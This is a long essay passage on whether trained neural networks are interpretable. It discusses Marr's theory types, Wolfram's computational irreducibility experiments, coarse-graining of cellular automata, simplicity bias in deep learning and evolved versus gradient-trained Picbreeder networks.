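Four decades earlier, the vision researcher David Marr had considered problems without a compact theory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that a problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what has to be computed, and why, separately from the method. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one, because its mathematics is the same whether a digital computer or a system of lenses carries it out. Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

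His candidate was the folding of a protein, a long chain of molecules that twists into a particular shape. Only a few of the forces on the chain are decisive at any moment, but they differ from one moment to the next, so a theory that leaves any of them out is likely to fail at some stage. In 1977, the most promising approach was to simulate the forces in detail and wait for the chain to settle. Networks are now good at predicting how proteins fold, a task that nobody knows how to program directly.

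Marr described a spectrum between Type 1 and Type 2 theories, and thought it was hard to tell which kind a problem had. He did not consider a problem hopeless because it had a Type 2 theory. He also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that there is none, since a large, clumsy program can obscure the key idea with small practical decisions. Similarly, the millions of weights in a trained image classifier could be a Type 2 theory of recognising objects, or they could obscure a simpler one.

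### Long lists and simple mechanisms

Balloons and Go are hard to compress for different reasons. The facts about balloons form a list. If a system stores them separately and looks them up when needed, its mechanism is simple even though the list is long. Similarly, no reader can hold a whole dictionary in mind, but anyone can explain how to use it, check an entry, and predict the effect of changing one definition. As plain text, the 1.5 megabytes for a language would fill a long but understandable book of about 250,000 words.

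Marr made a similar point about separating an object from its background in an image. He suspected that no single theory would cover this, because it depends on many facts about how matter holds together. People would have to work out those facts one by one, which was possible as long as the system was roughly modular, so that they could add a new piece without disturbing the rest. Lillicrap and Kording come close to this view themselves when they divide a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. They hope that people may be able to understand how the brain turns the data into computation, even if they can't understand the data.

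Go could be harder to explain, because the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and on how the game continues. If most of what a strong player knows consists of such interactions, separate entries would not capture it. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they store facts in separable pieces or mix them together.

Ierusalem and Senin replied directly to the advice about learning rules in the same year. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?* (2019), they object that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They compare explaining a network by its code to describing the brain in terms of physics. Programmers can trace the effects of a mistake in ordinary code, but they cannot always say why a change to a network's architecture makes it perform worse.

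Their objection is right about trained networks. The same training code, started from different random weights, could produce either of the two staircase-lamp networks, so no one could tell from the code alone which one was running. But learning rules can explain why a whole family of networks shares a property, and Lillicrap and Kording are right that these rules help people build new networks.

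Go also shows why Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how well people can understand something. Some Go programs learn entirely from games against themselves. If an engineer fixes the random choices with a short starting number, the training code and the rules of Go determine every weight of the finished network. A program that repeats the training and then plays is therefore a complete description of the player, and it is much shorter than the weights. Perfect play has an even shorter description, since a program could examine every possible continuation to the end. Marr noted that exhaustive search solves chess in principle, but he thought a useful theory would have to include more. Both of these Go players have low Kolmogorov complexity, but neither program shows a person why a particular move is good, and the second would not finish choosing its first move in any realistic time.

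So when Lillicrap and Kording say that Go has no compact description, they must mean that it has no short set of rules a person could apply at the board, which is a stricter standard than having a short program. Rao's theory doesn't require that a person could apply the program. A function counts as interpretable if its shortest program is short enough, no matter how long the program runs or how obscure it is.

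Clear programs are often longer than they need to be. Programmers split a task into named parts, repeat code that a cleverer program would reuse, and write comments that the computer ignores. Removing all of this makes a program shorter and harder to follow. The shortest possible program has no regularity left to remove, so it looks much like a string of coin tosses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it isn't obvious that a compressed zip file gives anyone a better understanding than the original. Ierusalem and Senin say that even if a model had 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights, people would understand the code better.

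*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three other ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it refers to, its length given what the reader already knows, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. The second depends on the reader, as opacity does in Humphreys's definitions. The word "parity" fully describes what the 512-unit network computes to a reader who knows the word, but a reader who doesn't needs a paragraph.

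### Whose capacity sets the limit

Rao's threshold treats human understanding as a fixed number of bits. Such a number probably does not exist, because people do not work from memory alone. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. The post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that if the missing capacity is only speed and memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

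If Deutsch is right, universality is a reason to think that learned models won't stay opaque forever, since the people trying to explain them are universal too. But the analogy with computers doesn't establish this, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Given enough paper and time, someone could do every multiplication in a language model's forward pass, arrive at the right next token, and still have no idea why the model produced it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a similar objection based on the Ackermann function, which has a three-line definition but values that quickly become too large to write down. With unlimited time and paper, someone might compute one of these values without being able to connect it to anything they understand about the world. People also understand many things that they have never computed.

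In an interview with Deutsch, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. He also doubted that people can expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch supposes. The survey measured what people can do now, so it doesn't rule out their learning much more. But knowing what people could understand in unlimited time doesn't much help someone who has to decide next month whether to trust a model.

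Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Deutsch's idea to neural networks. A model may use concepts that a person lacks. With effort and a good explanation, the person may be able to learn some of them. Any that remain are "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research cannot succeed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand intelligences whose explanatory knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for such an intelligence's behaviour, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people to use memory devices, cognitive tools and as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability needs at least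 the weak form, but they offer no arguments that either form is true. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture yet.

A network that performs well on inputs it has never seen probably contains something worth explaining. It must have picked up some regularity, since nobody can predict fresh coin tosses from old ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify structure with this kind of regularity, which allows a shorter description than a list of observations. The argument excludes the worst cases from the count of functions, those with no such regularity. It does not show that people could state the regularity a network has found, and the network may also have memorised some of its answers.

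The precision an explanation needs also affects whether people can follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". An engineer who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a much shorter explanation than one who has to guarantee its safety. Rao's κ(δ) expresses the same trade-off. It is probably the most useful idea in Rao's paper, because it turns "can people explain this model?" into a question about how much error they can accept.

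A good division into parts can help more than a higher threshold. Suppose a full account of a model takes a million bits and divides into 1,000 parts of 1,000 bits each. If each part affects only a few others, a reader can study one part at a time and remember only what its neighbours do. Teams understand large software systems this way, although no member knows all the code. But 1,000 parts make 499,500 pairs, and if any pair might matter at any moment, a reader can't learn any part's role separately. The account is then a Type 2 theory in Marr's sense. The practical limit therefore depends less on the length of an explanation than on how much of it a person must keep in mind at once.

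Computers can reduce that amount further. For a single output, a program could pick out the few parts that contributed and show only those, as an accountant finds the two or three tax rules behind one payslip. It could also check whether the parts, put back together, reproduce the model's behaviour on a large set of inputs. The reader then has to trust the program. This is reasonable if people can read it, but if it is another large network, they would need an independent way to test its explanations.

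## Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility

Universality guarantees that readable networks exist for many tasks, but training might rarely find them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has made the strongest case for this claim, which is step 3 of the argument. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024; published as a book by Wolfram Media in 2025), he trained systems simple enough to draw in full and looked at what they had learned. He concluded that training picks out computations that happen to give the right results, and that people should not expect to find a mechanism in them. He attributes this to computational irreducibility.

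### Two rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that update their colours at the same time, step by step, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 256 of these elementary rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

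Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A cell is therefore black after 1,000 steps exactly when it and the 1,000 cells on each side of it all started black. Checking those starting cells is a shortcut that avoids computing the steps in between.

Rule 146 is the same except that a white cell with exactly one black neighbour also turns black. From a random starting row, it produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. The obvious way to find a cell's colour after 1,000 steps is to carry out all 1,000.

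Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes about as much work as running it for n steps. He conjectured in the 1980s that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that such processes are common in nature.

Mathematicians have proved much less. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal Turing machine. Some problems cannot be solved in about n² steps on any machine, but can be solved in slightly more. A universal machine can run the program for such a problem with little delay, so a much faster universal machine would solve the problem in fewer steps than the problem requires, which is impossible. Rule 110 is also universal, and in 2004 it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility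 and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew to have been proved irreducible. For rule 146, irreducibility is a hypothesis.

Zwirn and Delahaye point out that a definition of irreducibility would be too strict if it required every method to pass through exactly the same states as the automaton. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one, which would be a different path but would save no work. They also stress that irreducibility makes sense only for processes that can go on without limit, because for any single finite computation there is always a faster program that prints the stored answer.

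### Patterns that die on time

Wolfram's first learning system was a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule has 27 outcomes. The goal was a pattern that grows from a single coloured cell, survives exactly 40 steps and then dies out. He started from a rule that does nothing and changed one outcome at a time at random, discarding any change that took the lifetime further from 40. This reached the goal. Different random changes led to different rules, and none of them seemed to use a clear "mechanical procedure".

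To get closer to a neural network, Wolfram used what he calls a rule array, in which each cell at each step follows one of two rules, in this case rule 4 or rule 146. These choices correspond to a network's weights. The search repeatedly flipped one choice at random and kept the change if the result was no worse. It easily found arrays in which the pattern survived for exactly 50 steps. A few of these arrays produced simple patterns, but most produced complicated ones that happened to die out at the right step.

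Wolfram then built a solution by hand. Under rule 4, a cell is black at the next step only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white. If the whole array uses rule 4, a single black cell therefore stays where it is forever. But rule 146 turns a black cell white if both its neighbours are white, so using it once, at that cell and at the step when the pattern should end, ends the pattern on time. This solution is easy to understand and needs only one exception to an otherwise uniform array, but random mutation normally doesn't find it.

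This comparison is the best evidence in the essay because the neat solution is known and the search usually doesn't find it. When people look inside a trained network and find a messy mechanism, they usually can't tell whether the task had a neater solution.

Wolfram also trained rule arrays to compute a step function, which jumps between a few fixed values. The position of a black cell represents the input x in the top row and the output f(x) in the bottom row. After 50,000 random mutations, an array came close to computing the function, and repeated runs almost always succeeded. He again saw no "identifiable mechanism" in the results.

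Logical functions gave a different comparison. The update for elementary rule 30, for example, has a short formula,

new colour = x XOR y XOR z XOR (y AND z)

where x, y and z are the left, middle and right cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Someone can lay this formula out in a rule array made of AND and XOR gates and, with a diagram of the formula as a guide, follow what each part does. The result is considerably larger than the smallest array that works, and larger than arrays found by mutation, but the smaller arrays look random. So the readable solution was the simplest one for the 50-step task, but it took extra space here, as clear programs often do.

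### A wall of found stones

Even very simple programs can behave in complicated ways. Wolfram concludes that machine learning samples this behaviour until some of it fits the goal, rather than building structured mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks that fit, so the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were available.

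Wolfram thinks irreducibility explains both why such crude searches succeed and why their solutions are hard to understand. In his account, the searches succeed because complicated behaviour offers many different solutions and enough effective randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. People can trace every step of a trained system, but he doesn't expect them to find a "global human-level explanation" of why the steps give the right answer.

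Wolfram concludes that builders can know in advance what a system will do only if they make it reducible, and that a reducible system can't use the full power of computation. He therefore thinks that training restricted to understandable solutions would probably not have had the successes of modern machine learning. Ball's suggested trade-off between a network's interpretability and its power relies on the same idea.

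Wolfram says that every irreducible process still contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that have shortcuts. The motion of each molecule in a gas may be irreducible, for instance, but the gas as a whole follows simple laws. He expects large learning systems to have such regularities too, and points to the smooth curves that show their error falling during training. But he doubts that these regularities will reveal how a system processes information. A science of machine learning would need pockets that correspond to things people can measure and care about.

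### From rule arrays to language models

The experiments show that a search can miss a readable solution most of the time, but the tasks may be partly responsible. The 50-step task has only one starting row and one target number, so a coincidence works as well as a mechanism. The step function has many inputs, but Wolfram trained on every starting row with a single black cell, which left no such rows for testing. When he tried rows with several black cells, the most common result was a blank row, and the function's two correct values were the next most common. People expect a language model to handle text it has never seen, and a coincidental solution is much less likely to work on such text.

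The search method also matters. With AND and XOR gates and a target of 30 steps, none of the solutions that Wolfram shows from random mutation looked mechanical. He then tried every single change at each step and made the one that helped most. Starting from a uniform array, this search took a slow but very "mechanical" path to a solution. The gates and the goal were the same, so what an array can compute doesn't explain the difference. But on the step function, the same method quickly got stuck.

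Networks learn by gradient descent, which resembles this second method in following the steepest improvement but adjusts all the weights slightly at once. The essay also includes ordinary networks trained this way, with about 100 parameters, and Wolfram found their inner workings hard to understand too. These networks are far smaller than a model with billions of weights. The extrapolation to such a model might be right, but the rule arrays can't establish it.

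His argument about power has another gap. The hand-built array meets the 50-step goal as well as the evolved arrays do, and the designed array for rule 30 computes the same function as the smaller, messier ones. In these cases, the understandable systems took more design effort or space but still did everything the task required. Wolfram accepts that it wasn't obvious at the outset whether learning has to use irreducible processes. His experiments suggest that a particular kind of search tends to use them, which is weaker than claiming that the tasks require them. The trade-offs of making real networks transparent have to be measured.

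### When complicated patterns have simple explanations

Wolfram judged his trained arrays mostly from pictures and did not prove that any of them was irreducible. He describes them as using processes that "we can expect to be" irreducible. By Zwirn and Delahaye's account, the term doesn't strictly apply to an array with a fixed number of rows and inputs, since someone could store all its answers in a table.

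One of Wolfram's later examples shows how misleading a picture can be. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) studies automata that double their input, eventually turning a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. One of them goes through a complicated, random-looking pattern before it settles. This takes about 9n steps, with irregular fluctuations, and from the times alone it would be very hard to rule out that the automaton fails on some large input.

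But Wolfram found a proof that it never does. The pattern can't spread, because its white edge either stays in place or moves inward. Inside the edge, the cells use only two colours and follow elementary rule 122. The edge could stop permanently only if the pattern inside died out, which never happens under rule 122. The edge therefore keeps moving inward until the automaton settles on the right answer. This short argument explains why the automaton works without predicting the colour of every cell.

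In the same essay, Wolfram counted 8,934 Turing machines of a certain small size that correctly add 1 to any number, and most of them work in fairly simple ways. Some look very complicated but follow a regular nested pattern. These machines came from a complete list, not a search by mutation, so they don't contradict the earlier results. They do show that a program drawn from all those that do a job need not be messy. How often such programs are messy depends on the job and the kind of program.

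Other machines in the essay support Wolfram's caution. One with four internal states correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62, but outputs 72 when given 63. A long record of correct outputs is therefore less reliable than knowing the mechanism. This is a reason to look for mechanisms, even if some will be hard to find.

### Predicting and explaining

Irreducibility limits our ability to predict a system's behavior without working through each step, but it does not prevent us from understanding the mechanism. Rule 146 may well be irreducible, but a reader can state its mechanism in one sentence and apply it with a pencil.

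Anyone with access to a language model can find its next token by running a forward pass, which is finite and usually takes a fraction of a second, so the lack of a quicker method hardly matters. But researchers still lack a useful account of the computation between input and output. Irreducibility doesn't imply that no such account exists, because it concerns only how much work a prediction takes. That work may still divide into parts whose roles someone can state.

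A shortcut would be more valuable for questions about many runs. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so running a model isn't a reliable way to find out whether it will ever give a dangerous answer. A model with a memory that works in a loop for thousands of steps is also closer to the open-ended processes Wolfram has in mind. In *What Is Ruliology?* (January 2026), he writes that a particular case of a rule may take an irreducible amount of work, while there may be no general method for answering a question about unlimited time. A single forward pass raises only the first difficulty, and in a mild form.

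### Simple rules at a larger scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducibility prevents prediction when people don't need every detail. They looked for exact coarse descriptions of all 256 elementary automata, first in their 2004 paper and more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and replaces each block with a single cell, according to some summary P. The summary works if there is a new rule B such that

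P(N steps of the old rule) = one step of B applied to P

for every starting row. People can then summarise the row first and run only B, and they will get the same large-scale picture as if they had run the original automaton and summarised at the end.

Rule 146 has a summary of this kind. It groups cells into blocks of three and counts a block as black only if all three of its cells are black. The rule for the blocks is then rule 128, the one with the shortcut. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row at the step before. Three steps back, there must have been nine, which make up three full blocks. To find out whether three neighbouring cells will all be black after 1,000 steps, someone only has to check whether the 2,003 cells centred on them all started black.

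Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all of Wolfram's classes of behaviour. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. Rule 154 and its variants behave fairly simply, so how complicated a rule looks doesn't fully explain the failures. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power, because the number of possible coarse descriptions grows very quickly with block size.

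Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, looked for elementary rules that coarsely describe other elementary rules, extending the search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. The old method of trying every summary would have taken about 10²⁸ years at that size, even at a thousandth of a second each. Their algorithm abandons a summary as soon as part of it fails. It found 56 more pairs in which one elementary rule describes another, all of which needed blocks of five or six cells. Nobody has a way to prove that such a list is complete.

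The count of 240 overstates the result, because some of the descriptions give almost no information. Rule 110, the one with a proof of irreducibility, never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. If a summary marks only that sequence as black, every block is white after one coarse step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this predictable aspect trivial. Even the description of rule 146 gives little information when the starting row is random. Only one block in 512 is black after the first coarse step and one in 32,768 after the second, while the small-scale pattern continues.

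A better example is Albert and Culik's universal automaton with 14 colours, whose rule was left partly open. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their colours in the undefined cases, then found an exact four-colour description in which no cell ever changes. This description captures three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores the more complicated details. A system can therefore be capable of any computation and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

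Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is not a good measure of physical complexity. Their work gives exact examples of Wolfram's pockets of reducibility. It also illustrates his worry about them, since which summaries work depends on the automaton, and these may not include the one a person wants. The description of rule 146, for example, is useful for studying large black regions but not single cells.

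It is also uncertain how far the result extends to networks. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute their success to every cell following the same rule. The table of outcomes for large blocks is enormous, but the eight outcomes of the original rule generate all of it, so it has many regularities that a summary can use. A network's weights differ from place to place, as do the choices in a rule array. Any large-scale simplicity in a network would have to come from another source, such as the data or the training.

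Wolfram's later work suggests one possible source. In *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), he returned to automata that evolve towards a goal. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, he found that they show "mechanoidal behavior", meaning mechanism-like features, whatever the goal. He argues there that computationally simple objectives force systems into pockets of reducibility. This softens his 2024 view that the solutions merely happened to work. It might not help much with language models, though, because continuing human text draws on many separate facts about the world and so may not be a computationally simple objective.

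## What training selects among the functions and mechanisms it could find

Wolfram's rule arrays learned by trial and error, mostly on tasks that had no new cases left for testing. Testing step 3 for large networks requires evidence about which functions gradient descent finds and how the trained networks compute them.

### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how flexible ordinary training is. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. Standard image networks still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training photographs, but did no better than chance on new ones. Training took only somewhat longer than with the true labels.

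Fifty thousand random choices among ten labels contain about 166,000 bits, and a program that reproduces them would almost certainly have to be at least nearly that long. So gradient descent can reach a mapping with no structure, like the lamp that follows coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, and one of their networks had 1.6 million.

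But any method that fits random labels perfectly must learn a function that encodes them, so the experiment can't show what training does when the data have a pattern and a simpler function would fit.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Devansh Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 different random starting points and checked them after one pass through the data. With real data, the networks nearly always got certain examples right and certain others wrong. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often the networks got them right, as one would expect if there was nothing to learn but the examples themselves. The researchers then randomised only some of the labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked early, before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, and fell as they memorised them.

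In these experiments, training picked up the shared patterns first and memorised what was left. A language model's training text contains plenty of shared patterns, such as grammar, and plenty to memorise, such as telephone numbers.

### Seven switches and random weights

Seven switches have 128 possible settings, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible rules for which settings turn on a lamp. If a network is trained on the right answers for 64 of those settings, 2^64 rules (about 18 billion billion) still fit perfectly. Nearly all of them look random on the other 64 settings, so choosing among them at random would give the right answer about half the time on those settings. Networks do much better than this when the true rule is simple, which means training doesn't select at random among the rules that fit.

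Part of the reason is that random weights produce some functions far more often than others. A single unit with two switches is enough to see it. Let the lamp be on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

and draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. With both switches down, the sum is zero and the lamp is off. If both weights are negative, the lamp is off in the other three settings too. If both are positive, it is on in all three. If one is positive and one negative, exactly one of the two single-switch settings lights the lamp, and raising both switches lights it half the time. The lamp therefore has 0, 1, 2 or 3 lit settings, each with a probability of one quarter. "Always off" is one of 16 possible rules for two switches, but random weights produce it a quarter of the time.

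Chris Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that this pattern continues with more switches. With seven switches, every number of lit settings from 0 to 127 is equally likely, so a single unit with random weights gives "always off" once in 128 tries, compared with once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a blind choice among all rules. Rules with about half of their settings lit vastly outnumber lopsided ones, so each lopsided rule is far more likely than it would be under a blind choice. Lopsided rules are also simple, because a short list of exceptions describes them.

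A single unit can't compute most rules, including the one for the staircase lamp, so in 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues tried networks with two hidden layers of 40 units each. They drew random weights a very large number of times and recorded which of the 2^128 possible functions each draw produced. The same functions often came up again, which would almost never happen if every function were equally likely. The repeated functions were simple, judged by how well a compression method shortened the list of 128 outputs.

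A general bound links the probability of a function to its complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f))

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights give f, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c is a constant that depends on the network but not on f. The bound follows from a standard coding method that gives an outcome with probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so more likely outcomes get shorter codewords. A program that contains the network's design can compute the whole code, so that program plus the codeword for f completely describes f. K(f) therefore can't exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by more than a constant, which rearranges to the bound. Ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about a thousand.

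The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can also be rare. Training can also miss a simple function, such as parity. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of certain switches are on, and the learner has to discover which switches matter. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the gradient is nearly the same whichever switches matter, so with more than a few dozen switches gradient descent gets almost no guidance and doesn't find the rule.

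The bias of randomly weighted networks toward simple functions matters little unless gradient descent preserves it. Mingard and colleagues tested this on Boolean functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They combined each function's probability under random weights with how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. This accurately predicted which functions networks learned through gradient descent. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the bias toward simple ones was strong enough to offset this growth. With a weaker bias, most of the functions would be complicated.

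They could also weaken the simplicity bias without changing the architecture, by making the random weights much larger. This puts the network in a chaotic regime, where a small change to the input can change the output unpredictably. The bias fades in this regime, and Mingard and colleagues prove that every function is equally likely in the fully chaotic limit. Networks with larger weights also generalised worse when the target was simple.

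This result counts heavily against the strong conclusion. The network can express the same functions in both regimes, so it is equally universal in both, but it tends to learn different functions in each. Step 3, applied to functions, therefore doesn't follow from universality. It also appears to be false in ordinary conditions, at least for small Boolean tasks, because training tends to find functions with short descriptions when the data allow them. However, people may not be able to follow even a short description, and none of these experiments looked at how the networks computed their outputs.

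### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers extend the idea of simplicity from functions to the mechanisms that compute them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that deep learning works because much of the structure in the world is itself algorithmic, and that networks acquire something like programs as they train. They expect these programs to be less clean than the ones people write, with many behaving like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". If so, step 3 would be partly right about implementations.

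Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of how learning works when many settings of the weights do the same thing. It concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps every possible setting of the weights and gives each a share of belief according to how well it fits. After n examples, the total belief Z in a small region of weights around a solution obeys, approximately,

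−log Z = ℓ·n + λ·log n

where ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if its weights can change in many directions with hardly any effect on the error, so that it lies in a broad basin.

If two solutions have equal errors but values of λ that differ by 2, then after 1,000 examples the simpler one is favored by a factor of about 1,000², or a million, ignoring smaller terms. The simpler solution can be favored even when its error is larger. If its average error is worse by 0.01, it loses 10 units of log-belief over 1,000 examples but gains about 14 for simplicity. After 10,000 examples it has lost 100 and gained only about 18, so the more accurate solution is favored.

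Two implementations of one function can lie in basins of different shapes and have different values of λ, so Bayesian learning can prefer one to the other although their outputs are identical. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani show this for Turing machines, which they blur slightly so that one machine can change smoothly into another.

Training can therefore favour some mechanisms over others, even though its objective measures only outputs. But the theorem is about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent doesn't always find the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. A low λ also means only that many nearby settings of the weights compute the same function, which doesn't imply that people could understand the mechanism.

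Training can also move a network from one kind of solution to another. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic. It learned those in fewer than 1,000 steps but got almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more. After about 79,000 steps, it suddenly solved nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Regular patterns in the units' responses had been forming gradually long before the test results improved.

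Here the transformer memorised first and generalised later, the opposite order to Arpit's experiments, so which solution is easier to reach evidently depends on the task. Training settings matter too. This run used weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training. Over eight runs with weight decay, the transformer typically took 98,000 steps to generalise, compared with 1,255,000 without it. After 10,000 steps of this run, the transformer had only a table of memorised answers, and it learned a general method later in training.

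### Circuits that use whatever works

A simple function can have a messy implementation because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a tidy mechanism has to meet extra conditions, such as keeping unrelated jobs separate. If nothing in training rewards those conditions, training will usually produce a mechanism that doesn't meet them.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure 100 logic cells on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a 1 kilohertz tone and another for a 10 kilohertz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock to measure the length of the waves, but Thompson provided none, and the search produced a working circuit after a few thousand generations.

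When he examined it, he found that only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a fixed value. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit relied on physical effects particular to those cells, which a designer would have avoided. The search scored only the output, so a stray electrical effect was as useful as a proper connection.

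A network running in software has no stray electricity to use, as Thompson's circuit did, but gradient descent can use any interaction between units. The function in Thompson's case was very simple, and a chip that can hold almost any digital circuit could have held a readable one with a clock.

The goal can also make a search produce separate parts. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). One goal was

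(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

which amounts to reporting whether two staircase lamps are both lit. With this goal held fixed, evolution found working circuits, but these usually lacked distinct parts for the two lamps. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and the same formula with OR in place of AND. Both versions need to know whether each lamp is lit. The circuits now evolved a separate module for each lamp and a third part to combine them, so that a few changes to the third part were enough to follow each switch.

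Neither goal specified modules, and the gates were the same throughout. Modules helped because the goals changed while their parts stayed the same. Language models are also trained on constantly changing tasks with shared parts, such as counting, which both a recipe and a tax form require. That may push their training towards reusable mechanisms, but an evolved circuit with four inputs is weak evidence for it.

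### The same skull from two networks

The closest comparison of mechanisms for a single function comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures, chose the ones they liked, and got 15 variations made by altering and crossing the chosen networks. The networks could gain connections over the generations. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to develop further. Nobody set an overall target, and many of the best pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them.

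In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, as ordinary layered networks that do exactly the same computation. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce its picture. The resulting pictures were practically indistinguishable from the originals.

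These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their inputs are just the points of a picture. Anyone can draw each hidden unit's responses to all the inputs as another picture, and show the whole network as rows of these pictures.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single unit can create it by applying a bell curve to the horizontal position, because the curve has the same height at equal distances to the left and right of its center. Later units that build on this one are symmetric too. Some units correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns.

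Symmetry does not clearly appear in any of the trained copy's 12 layers before the output. The units in these layers show irregular, finely detailed patchworks that look little like a skull, and they combine into a symmetric picture only in the last step.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight smears or breaks the picture. In the trained apple network, even a weight that alters the apple's size also changes the stem. The paper shows only a selection of these tests, but Kumar and colleagues say they chose representative examples that showed both methods at their best, and they published the full set.

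They call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be treated as one regularity, such as the symmetry between the two halves of a face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The contrast might have come from the networks' unusual mixture of activation functions, so the researchers repeated the training using only ReLUs. The resulting networks contained recognisable skull shapes, overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out at the end. These networks are a real example of the tangled lamp network imagined at the start.

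The trained network might still have been orderly in combinations of units, even if not in single ones. To check, Kumar and colleagues used a standard statistical method to find the combinations that varied most, and drew them. They looked slightly more organised than single units but much less orderly than the evolved network. Changing weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on how one describes the units, also produced meaningful variations in the evolved skull and distortions in the trained one. These results make a simple hidden order unlikely, though they don't rule out every kind.

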